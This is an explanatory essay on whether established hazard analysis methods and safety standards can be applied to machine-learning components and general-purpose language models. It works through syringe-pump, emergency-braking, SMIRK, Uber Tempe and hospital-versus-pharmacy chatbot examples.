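# Whether machine-learning systems can have a specified purpose for hazard analysis

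## How hazard analysis uses a statement of purpose

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for a system's hazards, their causes and the controls they require. Engineers use it for aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices, and they normally begin by writing down what the system is for, who will use it and where. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering as a discipline to around 1950 and traces it to the risks of space flight and some military equipment. Early safety engineers looked mostly for things that break. The spread of autonomous machines has since led engineers to ask also whether a system is safe when it does exactly what its designers intended.

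Machine learning makes the opening step harder. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, can still have one job, such as spotting pedestrians for a car. But a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many distinct tasks, and its developer releases it without one fixed use. Whether anyone can do a hazard analysis of such a model depends on what the established methods use a statement of purpose for, which varies between methods.

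### Hazards, failures and intended use

Most of the vocabulary comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In a system, a hazard is usually a state or condition that leads to harm in some circumstances, such as a pump running faster than it should. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

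The definition of "harm" varies by field. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) includes physical injury and damage to health, but not damage to property. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) includes damage to property, such as data. McDermid and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models worry about a still wider range of harms, including help with cyber-attacks and the manipulation of politics.

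ISO's 2010 machinery standard defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, so an analyst must know what the item had to do before calling an event a failure. A note excludes items consisting only of software. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), drops that note and allows that a fault can come from a deficiency in specification or design. The draft is not in force. The vote on it failed, according to the machinery-compliance firm IBF Solutions, and a third draft went out for public comment in August 2026.

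A system can be hazardous without failing, as a working saw is whenever its blade turns. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects on this ground to AI developers who equate safety with a system meeting its intent, and illustrates the difference with two requirements for an automated car. The system requirement is that the car takes the correct lane for a coming turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and break the second in the same manoeuvre. An analyst can therefore use the intended function to identify the behaviour whose consequences need examining, but not to conclude that the system is safe.

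Intended use is the use for which a supplier provides a system, including its users and conditions. For machinery, ISO defines it by the instructions. For medical devices, ISO defines it by the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and information, and lists what these typically cover: the medical indication, patient population, part of the body, user profile, environment and operating principle. Of the three definitions, only the one in the general ISO/IEC guide covers cases where the supplier provides no such information, in which "generally understood patterns of usage" determine the intended use.

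Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour makes likely. ISO's medical-device standard counts both intentional and unintentional misuse. Under ISO's 2025 machinery draft, a risk assessment does not cover illegal misuse, except for cyber threats, or anything that is not readily predictable. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions under the two texts about whether to include a fraudster's use of a chatbot.

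In the ISO/IEC guide's procedure, the analyst identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, before looking for hazards. The analyst then estimates and evaluates the risks and reduces any that are not tolerable. For machinery, the first step is to determine the machine's "limits". ISO's definition of risk analysis includes those limits, so an exercise that omits them is not strictly a risk analysis.

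The 2025 draft from ISO spells the limits out in some detail:

- Use limits cover operating modes, the training and physical abilities of users, and how much bystanders, children included, know about the danger.
- Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it.
- Time limits cover the lifetime of the machine and its parts, and the service intervals.
- Other limits include the materials to process, the temperature range and whether the machine can work outdoors.

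The draft's use limits also include limitations on the use of artificial intelligence, with the type of training data as the example. This placement is sensible because a vision system trained only on daylight images is limited in its use, much like a machine that must stay dry.

### Three methods applied to a syringe pump

A syringe pump pushes a drug into a patient at a set rate. McDermid and colleagues give a wrong dose rate as an example of a hazard. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 millilitres an hour of a strong painkiller.

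**HAZOP** (hazard and operability study) explores how a system might depart from its intended function. The analysts pick a part of the design and state what it should do. They go through a fixed list of guidewords, ask what each would mean for that function, look for causes and consequences, and record what needs fixing. iTeh Standards' *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, a vendor's summary of the standard for the method, describes guidewords as a way to find deviations from design intent. The standard itself, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has a clause on design requirements and design intent.

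For the pump, "none" means that no drug flows while the patient should be getting 5 millilitres an hour, so the pain comes back. "Too much" might mean 50 millilitres an hour, which could stop the patient's breathing. "Other than" means that the pump delivers the wrong liquid at 5 millilitres an hour.

Without the prescription, the analysts could still go through the guidewords, but they could not tell a deviation from normal service. A flow of zero is correct before the nurse starts the infusion and after it ends, so "none" would no longer identify a problem. Fifty millilitres an hour may be the right rate for a more dilute drug, so the analysts could not call it "too much". Nor could they call a liquid the wrong one until somebody had said which was right. McDermid and colleagues note in a footnote that the idea of deviation works for conventional systems "up to a point", because the scope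 of those systems is narrow enough for people to say what they are deviating from. They leave the question of how the idea would carry over to general-purpose AI to further research.

**Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. McDermid and colleagues mention a valve that sticks and a resistor that fails open circuit, meaning it stops conducting. If the resistor is in the circuit that measures the motor's speed, its failure makes the controller read a speed of zero and drive the motor harder, and the patient gets too much of the drug. Designers try to ensure that no single failure can produce a hazard, so they might add a second, independent speed sensor.

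Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses the prescription late, when the analyst judges whether a failure's effect is dangerous. It starts from a list of parts, with the job of each part and its known ways of failing. This information is usually available for hardware. Khlaaf explains that engineers have clear expectations of what a hardware part does and can measure how often it fails, for instance as a mean time between failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and will recur until somebody changes it. FMEA also examines parts one by one, so it tends to miss problems caused by interactions between working parts.

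**Fault tree analysis** works in the opposite direction, from a known hazard down to its causes. The analyst writes the hazard at the top, in this case "the pump delivers far more than the prescribed rate", and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, or with an AND gate if they must occur together, then repeats the question for each cause until the branches end in basic faults.

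With probabilities attached, the tree becomes a calculation. Suppose that an excessive rate reaches the patient only if the motor overspeeds (1 chance in 1,000 per infusion) and the alarm also fails (1 in 100). These are invented figures. If the two events are independent, an AND gate multiplies them:

P(motor overspeeds and alarm fails) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is 1 infusion in 100,000. For an OR gate, engineers add the probabilities and subtract the chance that both events occur, which is small enough to ignore when the events are rare and independent. The multiplication is wrong if the motor controller and the alarm share a power supply, because a single electrical fault could then disrupt the motor and disable the alarm. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and much of the work in a fault tree is finding such links.

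A fault tree needs a hazard at the top and enough knowledge of the design to draw the branches, but it does not need an intended value for every function. In this example, the word "prescribed" introduced an intended value, but the analyst could have written "the patient stops breathing" at the top instead, which is bad whatever the pump is for. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method, starts with losses like this that people want to avoid. The objection is that somebody still has to work out how the pump could cause the loss, which depends on who is connected to it and what is in the syringe.

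### How the setting changes the hazards

A full description of a design does not supply that missing information. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory with identical hardware and software. In the care home, it may have to handle frail people who move unpredictably. The controls there include a limit on its contact force, and the analysts pay particular attention to the integrity of the control software. In the factory, maintenance staff are the most likely to get hurt. The most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

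One could try to analyse the robot for every setting at once. The car industry does something similar with a "safety element out of context", a component that its makers analyse independently of any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found this difficult. The component was a flat electric motor, and a manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. Covering all the possibilities was more complex than analysing an actual design. This is only one case, and it comes from people whose profession is analysis in context, so it does not prove much alone. But the motor only had to turn wheels and had a handful of possible arrangements, whereas nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

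### What "purpose" can mean

"Purpose" has covered several different things so far, and the pump helps to pull them apart.

The **declared use** is the use the supplier states, such as trained nurses using the pump to infuse certain drugs into adult hospital patients. The **specified function** is what the design requires the pump to do, which is to deliver the drug at the set rate within some tolerance. The **actual use** is what people do with the pump. A ward might use it for a drug that the manual does not list, or a family might operate it at home.

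A pump can perform its specified function perfectly while a family uses it in a way the supplier never declared. Hazard analysis methods also draw on specified function, declared use and actual use differently. HAZOP examines the specified function. Analysts normally base their picture of the users and the setting on the declared use, which EU law calls the "intended purpose", but any harm occurs in actual use. The fallback in the ISO/IEC definition in effect lets analysts infer the intended use from actual use when the supplier has declared nothing.

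Some definitions of hazard include a purpose. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to uphold its intended functionality, which depends on the application. A simple classifier violates its intended functionality when it assigns a wrong label, while a tool that screens job applications must also avoid discriminating by gender. This definition is workable for the systems they have in mind, such as an industrial tool for power grids. But it would imply that a model with no intended functionality has no hazards, which can't be right if the model could help somebody make a weapon. The broader ISO/IEC definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm does not have this problem.

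### Models, systems and general purpose

The model is the trained network, which turns an input into an output. The system is the model together with its software, its users, the organisation around it and its surroundings. Usage varies, and Schnitzer and colleagues use "AI system" for the software and "AI application" for the larger whole. In their example of a self-driving car, the software contains separate models for lanes and for pedestrians, and the application includes the vehicle and the place where it operates. The wider system need not be a machine. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a procedure for sentencing offenders.

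The distinction between a model and the system it belongs to matters because a model's output does harm only through a system. A pedestrian detector that misses a child hurts nobody if no vehicle acts on the result. Even when a chatbot's words distress a reader directly, the reader's age and state of mind are facts about the system, and inspecting the network would not reveal them.

A model is general-purpose if it can do many distinct tasks and its developer releases it without one fixed use. McDermid and colleagues discuss language models that a company trains further to plan voyages for autonomous ships. The resulting system has a specific task and a known setting, so a marine safety engineer could begin a hazard analysis, even though the model could have written poems or computer code before that training. But people also use language models directly, for whatever task they like. Hazard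 analysis is difficult for a general-purpose model at release, and for any product that invites users to ask for anything, because neither has one specified purpose.

### The inputs each method needs

| Input | In the syringe pump example | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Users and setting | Trained nurses, adult patients, a hospital ward | All three methods, to judge whether an effect is harmful |
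| An intended function with a definite value | 5 millilitres an hour of the prescribed drug | HAZOP, before it can start |
| Parts with known jobs and known ways of failing | Valve, resistor, motor | FMEA from the start; fault trees at their lowest level |
| A named hazard | Delivery far above the prescribed rate | Fault tree analysis, before it can start |
| Knowledge of how causes lead to effects | Circuit diagram and control logic | FMEA and fault trees throughout; HAZOP when it looks for causes |

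An input may be missing because nobody has written it down, in which case a developer could be told to write it. But if there is nothing definite to write, demanding a statement of purpose would produce a document and very little analysis. The questions are then which of these inputs a general-purpose model lacks and which methods need them.

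## Learned systems with one fixed job

A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images has no written rules for doing so, but it can still have a specified purpose. The purpose of a car's automatic emergency braking system is to avoid hitting people, and engineers can write that down before they decide whether to use a camera, a radar or both. They then derive requirements for the network from the system's purpose, much as they would for the motor in a syringe pump.

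### What the standards require

The car industry has the most developed rules for doing this. ISO 26262, its standard for functional safety, starts with an "item definition", which describes a function of the vehicle, its interfaces with the rest of the car and the conditions in which it operates. Analysts then ask how the item could malfunction. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the standard ties its definition of a hazard to malfunctioning behaviour. Two obvious malfunctions of an emergency brake are failing to brake for a person and braking for no reason. For each malfunction, the analysts rate the severity of the harm, how often the driving situation arises and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine how rigorous the development must be.

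A learned detector can miss a person without any malfunction in this sense. The camera works and the software runs as written, but the network gives the wrong answer because the person looks unlike anyone in its training images. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process. Engineers specify the function, identify the risks and, where a risk is unacceptable, look for the conditions that trigger it, such as low sun or a coat the colour of the road. If the system responds badly to such a condition, they change the function and update the requirements. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is small enough. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate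 attacks.

ISO 21448 still depends on a stated function, but its analysts treat the statement itself as a possible source of harm. Under ISO 26262, analysts use the stated function to identify malfunctions.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Under it, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, manage the datasets as part of the safety work and build an argument that their evidence is sufficient. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO publishes for use before a full standard is ready.

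The most detailed free account of how to pass requirements down comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The process starts from the system's safety requirements, which a hazard analysis must already have produced. Their pedestrian example becomes more specific at each level:

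- **The component:** when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Nothing in this requirement mentions machine learning.
- **The model:** the box that the model draws around a person must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The model must also detect people with an accuracy of at least 93%, whatever their pose and across a defined range of lighting.
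- **The data:** the images must come from a camera mounted roughly where the car's camera will be, and must cover the times of day and lighting in which the car will drive.

The resulting safety case, a structured argument that the component is acceptably safe for its use and setting, includes an explicit assumption that the component was given the right requirements. AMLAS leaves proving this to the safety case for the whole system. AMLAS deals mainly with models trained on labelled examples before deployment, particularly those that sort inputs into classes.

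Standards outside the car industry are less advanced. ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is meant to be used alongside the safety standards of individual industries. The scope of Part 1 includes AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

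In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for products that use machine learning. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from that month gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while the working group's page gave 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). The two bodies evidently missed the June target, since EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development.

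### Requirements for an emergency brake

Suppose a car has an emergency brake for city streets with a 50 km/h limit. On a dry road it can slow down at 7 metres per second squared, and half a second passes between the detector reporting a pedestrian and the brakes biting. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

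13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 6.9 + 13.8 ≈ 21 metres

The detector must report the pedestrian when the car is at least 21 metres away. It also needs time to process images. If it gets half a second, which is five images at ten images a second, the car travels another 7 metres, so the detector has to start recognising people at 28 metres. On a wet road, where the car might slow down at only 5 metres per second squared, that distance rises to 33 metres. An engineer might round this up to 35 metres. The car covers 35 metres in about 2.5 seconds, and somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 4 metres in that time, so the requirement has to include people who are still on the pavement.

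The acceptable miss rate depends on how many collisions are tolerable, which the detector's developers cannot work out from the images. If drivers fail to react to a pedestrian in their path once in every million kilometres, and the fleet covers a billion kilometres a year, the brake would face 1,000 emergencies a year. If the manufacturer and its regulator will tolerate one collision a year from a missed pedestrian, the detector may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. These figures are invented, but a real derivation would need the same quantities.

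Converting this into a miss rate per image is harder. Suppose the car brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in any of the five images. If the misses are independent, the detector can miss the pedestrian in a quarter of all images, since 0.25⁵ is about 0.001. But the images are only a tenth of a second apart, and a dark coat that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next. If the detector always misses either all five images or none, it can miss only 1 image in 1,000. The tolerable rate per image is between 0.1% and 25%, so it makes more sense to set the limit per encounter.

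**Data requirements.** The training images must show people at all distances up to at least 35 metres, on the road and on the pavement, standing, walking and running. They must include children, wheelchair users, people carrying things and people half hidden by parked cars, in all the light and weather in which the brake will operate. The data should also be balanced. As an example of imbalance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women as well.

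**Verification test.** The testers need people and streets that the developers did not use in training. About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, if the encounters resemble those in real traffic. The testers should also drive the complete car at 50 km/h toward a moving dummy, on wet and dry surfaces, and check that the car stops in time.

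Every number here came from the car and its surroundings. On a forklift truck moving at 10 km/h, with equally good brakes and the same delay, the same network would have to report a person from only 2 metres away. But it would have to recognise people crouching beside shelves, which the city car would seldom encounter.

### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues carried out this kind of exercise for a simulated car and published the full safety case in 2022. Their emergency brake, SMIRK, combined a radar with a small off-the-shelf image network of about 7.5 million parameters. They stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The detector is old and the evidence comes only from a simulator, but this is one of the few published examples that show every step.

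SMIRK's developers deliberately chose an easy operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system should work properly. The domain covered rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moved in a straight line at a constant speed. The main safety requirement was to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian was imminent.

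A hazard workshop based on ISO 26262 identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", in which the car brakes when it should not. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. To limit ghost braking, the team added a runtime monitor, a second network that rejects a detection if the image looks too different from the training data.

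The detector's requirements included numerical limits, such as 93% accuracy. The team took that figure from an illustration in AMLAS and then checked it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and system tests. Unlike in the example above, the team did not derive the limits from a tolerable number of collisions.

For data, the team ran 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, and 20 with each of five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. They trained the network on three of the figures and kept three others for independent verification: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The verification set had 208,884 images and gave these results:

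| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor solved that problem but made the detector miss pedestrians at close range about 18 times as often, although the miss rate was still within the limit.

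Of the 2,762 misses the monitor added across all distances, 2,546 were on images of adult men. The only adult man in the verification set was the construction worker. The monitor had learned what was normal from three figures in casual or business clothes, so it probably rejected him because he was dressed differently. On a real road, construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing in front of a car.

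The last row of the table also conflicts with the paper's list of requirements, under which 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss. That would allow two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, not 3%. By that limit, the detector with its monitor failed, although the team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The discrepancy may just be a drafting error.

The team then tested the whole braking system. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, it braked at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. With the brakes and delay in the city example, a car at that speed needs 26 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector would not have prevented the collision.

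SMIRK is good evidence that engineers can pass a fixed purpose all the way down to a learned component and test the result. It is much weaker evidence that they can define a pedestrian, because its simulation contained only eight, all upright, and the team's scripts placed everything that appeared on the road.

### Why a stated purpose is not a full specification

Engineers choose a network's structure, its training data and the measure of error that training should reduce, but not which features of an image the network will use to recognise a person. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that this opacity rules out the thorough understanding that assurance normally depends on. The opacity also limits failure modes and effects analysis, because engineers can list only the failure modes of a learned detector that testing has found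 so far.

The other difficulty is defining "pedestrian". The word presumably includes a child on a scooter and somebody who has fallen over in the road, but SMIRK's requirements excluded anyone sitting or lying down. A competent driver would brake for all of them without a definition. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people implicitly intend and what the requirements state a "semantic gap". This gap mattered less when a human driver watched the road, because the manufacturer could leave the interpretation to the driver.

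Developers often use data in place of a written specification. For example, they collect many labelled pictures of pedestrians instead of defining a pedestrian, and the labels in effect become the specification. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model design made 30% fewer errors once three retinal specialists settled disagreements about the right answer by discussion instead of by majority vote. Examples are also least helpful for rare events, which include most safety incidents, because there are few to collect.

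The best-known crash of a self-driving test car shows how a gap like this can kill someone. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 100 metres away, travelling at roughly 70 km/h. With the brakes and delay in the city example, it could have stopped in under 40 metres.

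The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The system classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber had also built in a one-second delay to limit false alarms, which postponed braking after the system finally detected an emergency. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

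People designed the system without allowing for jaywalkers, and they could have made the same mistake in ordinary software, so machine learning is not the only cause. A stated purpose would also have helped, since analysts who began with "drive on city streets without hitting anyone" could have asked where people cross. The gap between a purpose and a full specification therefore existed before learned components. Learning makes it harder to close, because an engineer cannot search a network's parameters for a missing case as they can with written rules.

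### How far engineers can narrow the gap

One reply to this objection is that engineers can do without a complete definition of a pedestrian and write partial requirements, each of which rules out a known kind of error. After Tempe, for example, they could require the system to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to expect people anywhere on the road. Such requirements are easy to test and worth having, but each deals with a problem somebody has already thought of. The search for unknown scenarios under ISO 21448 should find more problems, although it cannot show that none remain.

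Data requirements help in a similar way. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard detectors find light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. A developer can require balanced data and limit the misses allowed for each group, so that a good average does not hide a bad result for some people. This works once the developer knows which groups to compare. SMIRK's team reported results for men, women and children, and the construction worker's clothes affected the result only because he was the only man in the set.

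Runtime monitors are the most promising of these measures, because they can act on cases that nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes. This works best when a guard can measure the danger directly. For example, a mechanical limit on a syringe pump's flow would work however badly a learned controller behaved.

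A car is harder to guard, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, because the guard has to detect what is on the road, which usually requires learned perception. Radar can avoid some of this. SMIRK's radar logic calculated the time to a collision by ordinary arithmetic, without recognising the object. If the radar could trigger braking for anything in the way, the requirement would not need to mention pedestrians. But the car would then also brake hard for a traffic cone, which Borg and colleagues count as ghost braking. To avoid that, the system needs a learned component to tell people from cones. The monitor that SMIRK used for this purpose was trained on the same three figures as the detector, which is why its result for the construction worker is worrying.

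These measures narrow the gap enough for a useful hazard analysis. The analysts know the users and the setting, and can name the hazards and set definite limits on the detector's job. In a restricted setting, such as a warehouse where everyone wears the same vest, the measures may also be enough to support a safety case. On open city streets, they leave real uncertainty about which people the detector will miss, which a better statement of the brake's purpose would do little to reduce.

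## The view that a use must be fixed first

Engineers analyzing a car's emergency braking system know how fast the car will go and that a pedestrian could die if the detector misses them, so they can derive the detector's requirements from those facts. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have such facts at release. Some safety engineers conclude that a hazard analysis is possible only for each application, not for the model itself. On this view, engineers could analyze the hazards of a hospital's record-keeping software or a pharmacy's chatbot, but not those of the language model used in both.

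The argument has five steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on who uses it, for what and in what surroundings.
2. Engineers verify a system against requirements, and the requirements come from its use.
3. How much risk people will tolerate also depends on the use.
4. A general-purpose model has more uses than anybody can list.
5. Analysts can therefore assess the applications of a general-purpose model one at a time, but not the model as such.

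### The case for each step

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a safety question has little meaning until somebody specifies a context. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the reader should click on a link, and the same text would be harmless from a colleague. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model is never given. A developer who wanted to rule out phishing by changing the model would have to make it refuse to write emails.

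The phishing argument works well for a model that answers one request at a time, but much less well for an agent that carries out a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to watch for AI that could automate a whole attack: researching the victim, writing the email, taking over the account, stealing the data and hiding the traces. Such a system would have the missing context, because it would be the one breaking into the account.

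Verification depends on use. A manufacturer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and a tester can then load it and see whether it holds. The same rod may pass for one job and fail for another. Testers of a language model can look for known kinds of failure, but they can't say which results count as a pass until somebody says what the model has to be good enough for.

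**Tolerable risk.** *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes safety integrity levels, the grades that engineers give to protective functions. A function at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level only 0.001% to 0.01%. A failure rate that is acceptable for one function can therefore be a thousand times too high for another.

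McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Tests sometimes find that tens of percent of jailbreaks succeed, whereas conventional safety targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations, or fewer. They argue that whether the jailbreak figures are really so far from acceptable depends on the context of use, which the tests mostly leave out.

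Khlaaf and Myers West add that the public should decide, through its representatives and regulators, what level of risk is tolerable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people face in ordinary life. People could debate that figure because they knew what a nuclear power station was for. It is hard to see what figure they could debate for a model that might be used to write a birthday poem or to help select a military target.

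Khlaaf argued in 2023 that general-purpose models had so many applications that their risks had become intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf drew a comparison with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle across all domains. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before doing anything else. In a later paper, Khlaaf and Myers West apply the comparison to the armed forces, arguing that a model's scores on puzzles or a sample of generic tasks would not show that it was fit for command and control.

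### Khlaaf's operational design domain

Khlaaf's remedy is to write down the missing conditions. Engineers of automated cars already do this with an operational design domain, which might restrict a car to motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf proposes a version for AI in general, with five categories:

- **Application** is the field in which people use the system, such as human health, law or finance.
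- **Users and agents** include the people who use the system, the people it makes judgements about and the people who labelled its training data. If a person is supposed to oversee the system, the analyst must say what that person is there to do. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles, because a vague promise of human oversight can hide a risk.
- **Vector** is the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the model's code or the screen that shows the output.
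- **Protected characteristics** include age, disability, race and language.
- **Assets** are what the organisation could lose, including data, money and staff.

The analysts choose one application and decide how much of the system to examine. They go through every category and subcategory, including those that don't look risky, and ask what hazards could arise from combinations of them. For each hazard they record a trigger, the potential effects, a severity and a frequency. Severity is rated 1 (catastrophic, which includes death), 2 (critical), 3 (major) or 4 (minor), and frequency is rated from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings together form a risk index. Khlaaf gives a rating of 2B to a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represents some groups of patients.

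The analysts then add controls, rate the hazard again and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains. The controls become safety requirements. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, even when several uses share a risk, because the risk's source and consequences may differ between them.

### One model in a hospital and a pharmacy

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. A hospital doctor corrects and signs each draft. A pharmacy uses the same model in an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and nobody checks an answer before the patient reads it. The entries below are invented, but the fields are Khlaaf's.

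| Field | Discharge summaries | Pharmacy questions | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Human health: record of a hospital stay | Human health: advice on medicines | Only in the detail |
| Users and agents | Hospital doctor who corrects the draft; family doctor who relies on it | Patient or carer, with no pharmacist present | Yes |
| Vector | Hospital notes go in, a letter comes out | The patient's own words go in, a chat message comes out | Yes |
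| Protected characteristics | Age, health status | Age, health status, language, disability | Partly |
| Assets | Hospital records, doctors' time | Dispensing records, pharmacists' time | Partly |
| Hazard | The draft omits that the hospital stopped a blood thinner | The answer approves ibuprofen for somebody on a blood thinner | Yes |
| Trigger | The decision appears only in a late note | The patient does not mention the blood thinner | Yes |
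| Potential effect | Serious bleeding after the family doctor renews the drug | Serious bleeding after the patient takes both drugs | No |
| Severity | 1, catastrophic | 1, catastrophic | No |
| Controls | Software copies the medicines list straight from the prescribing record; the doctor compares it with the draft | The app checks the dispensing record and passes questions about combining drugs to a pharmacist | Yes |

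The broadest category, human health, is the same for both uses, so an analyst who considered only that category could easily have approved the pharmacy's chatbot based on the hospital's assessment. Most of the useful differences come from the users and the vector. The hospital model may omit a relevant fact that is in its input, whereas the pharmacy model may never receive that fact.

The uses also differ in how often an error reaches somebody. Suppose the model makes a serious error about medicines in 1 of every 200 outputs at both the hospital and the pharmacy. The hospital produces 10,000 summaries a year, so 50 drafts contain such an error. If the doctors catch nine out of ten of these errors, 5 faulty summaries leave the hospital, or 1 in 2,000. The pharmacy answers 200,000 questions a year and nobody checks the answers, so 1,000 patients get a dangerous answer.

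In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" (C) means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. That makes the pharmacy's hazard a 1C, while the hospital's is 1D at worst. But if busy doctors caught only half of the errors, 1 summary in 400 would still be faulty, and the hospital's hazard would also be a 1C. The doctor's check affects the rating as much as the model's accuracy does, and a developer testing the model before release could not measure how well doctors check.

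### The York safety argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York propose a template for safety cases with the same priority. The overall argument is meant to be "balanced, integrated and grounded". Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The next level covers the whole system in its setting, and the level below that covers the models inside it. The template has separate modules for models trained for one purpose and for general-purpose models, and analysts can link the two when a company adapts a general-purpose model for a specific job.

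The system argument has to show that the system is safe enough both inside and outside its defined operating context. Any product with a chat window is hard to keep inside that context. A car built for motorways has to be driven off them to leave its operating context, but a patient can take the pharmacy's chatbot outside its context by typing a sentence about chest pain. The pharmacy therefore needs a control for questions it never meant the chatbot to answer.

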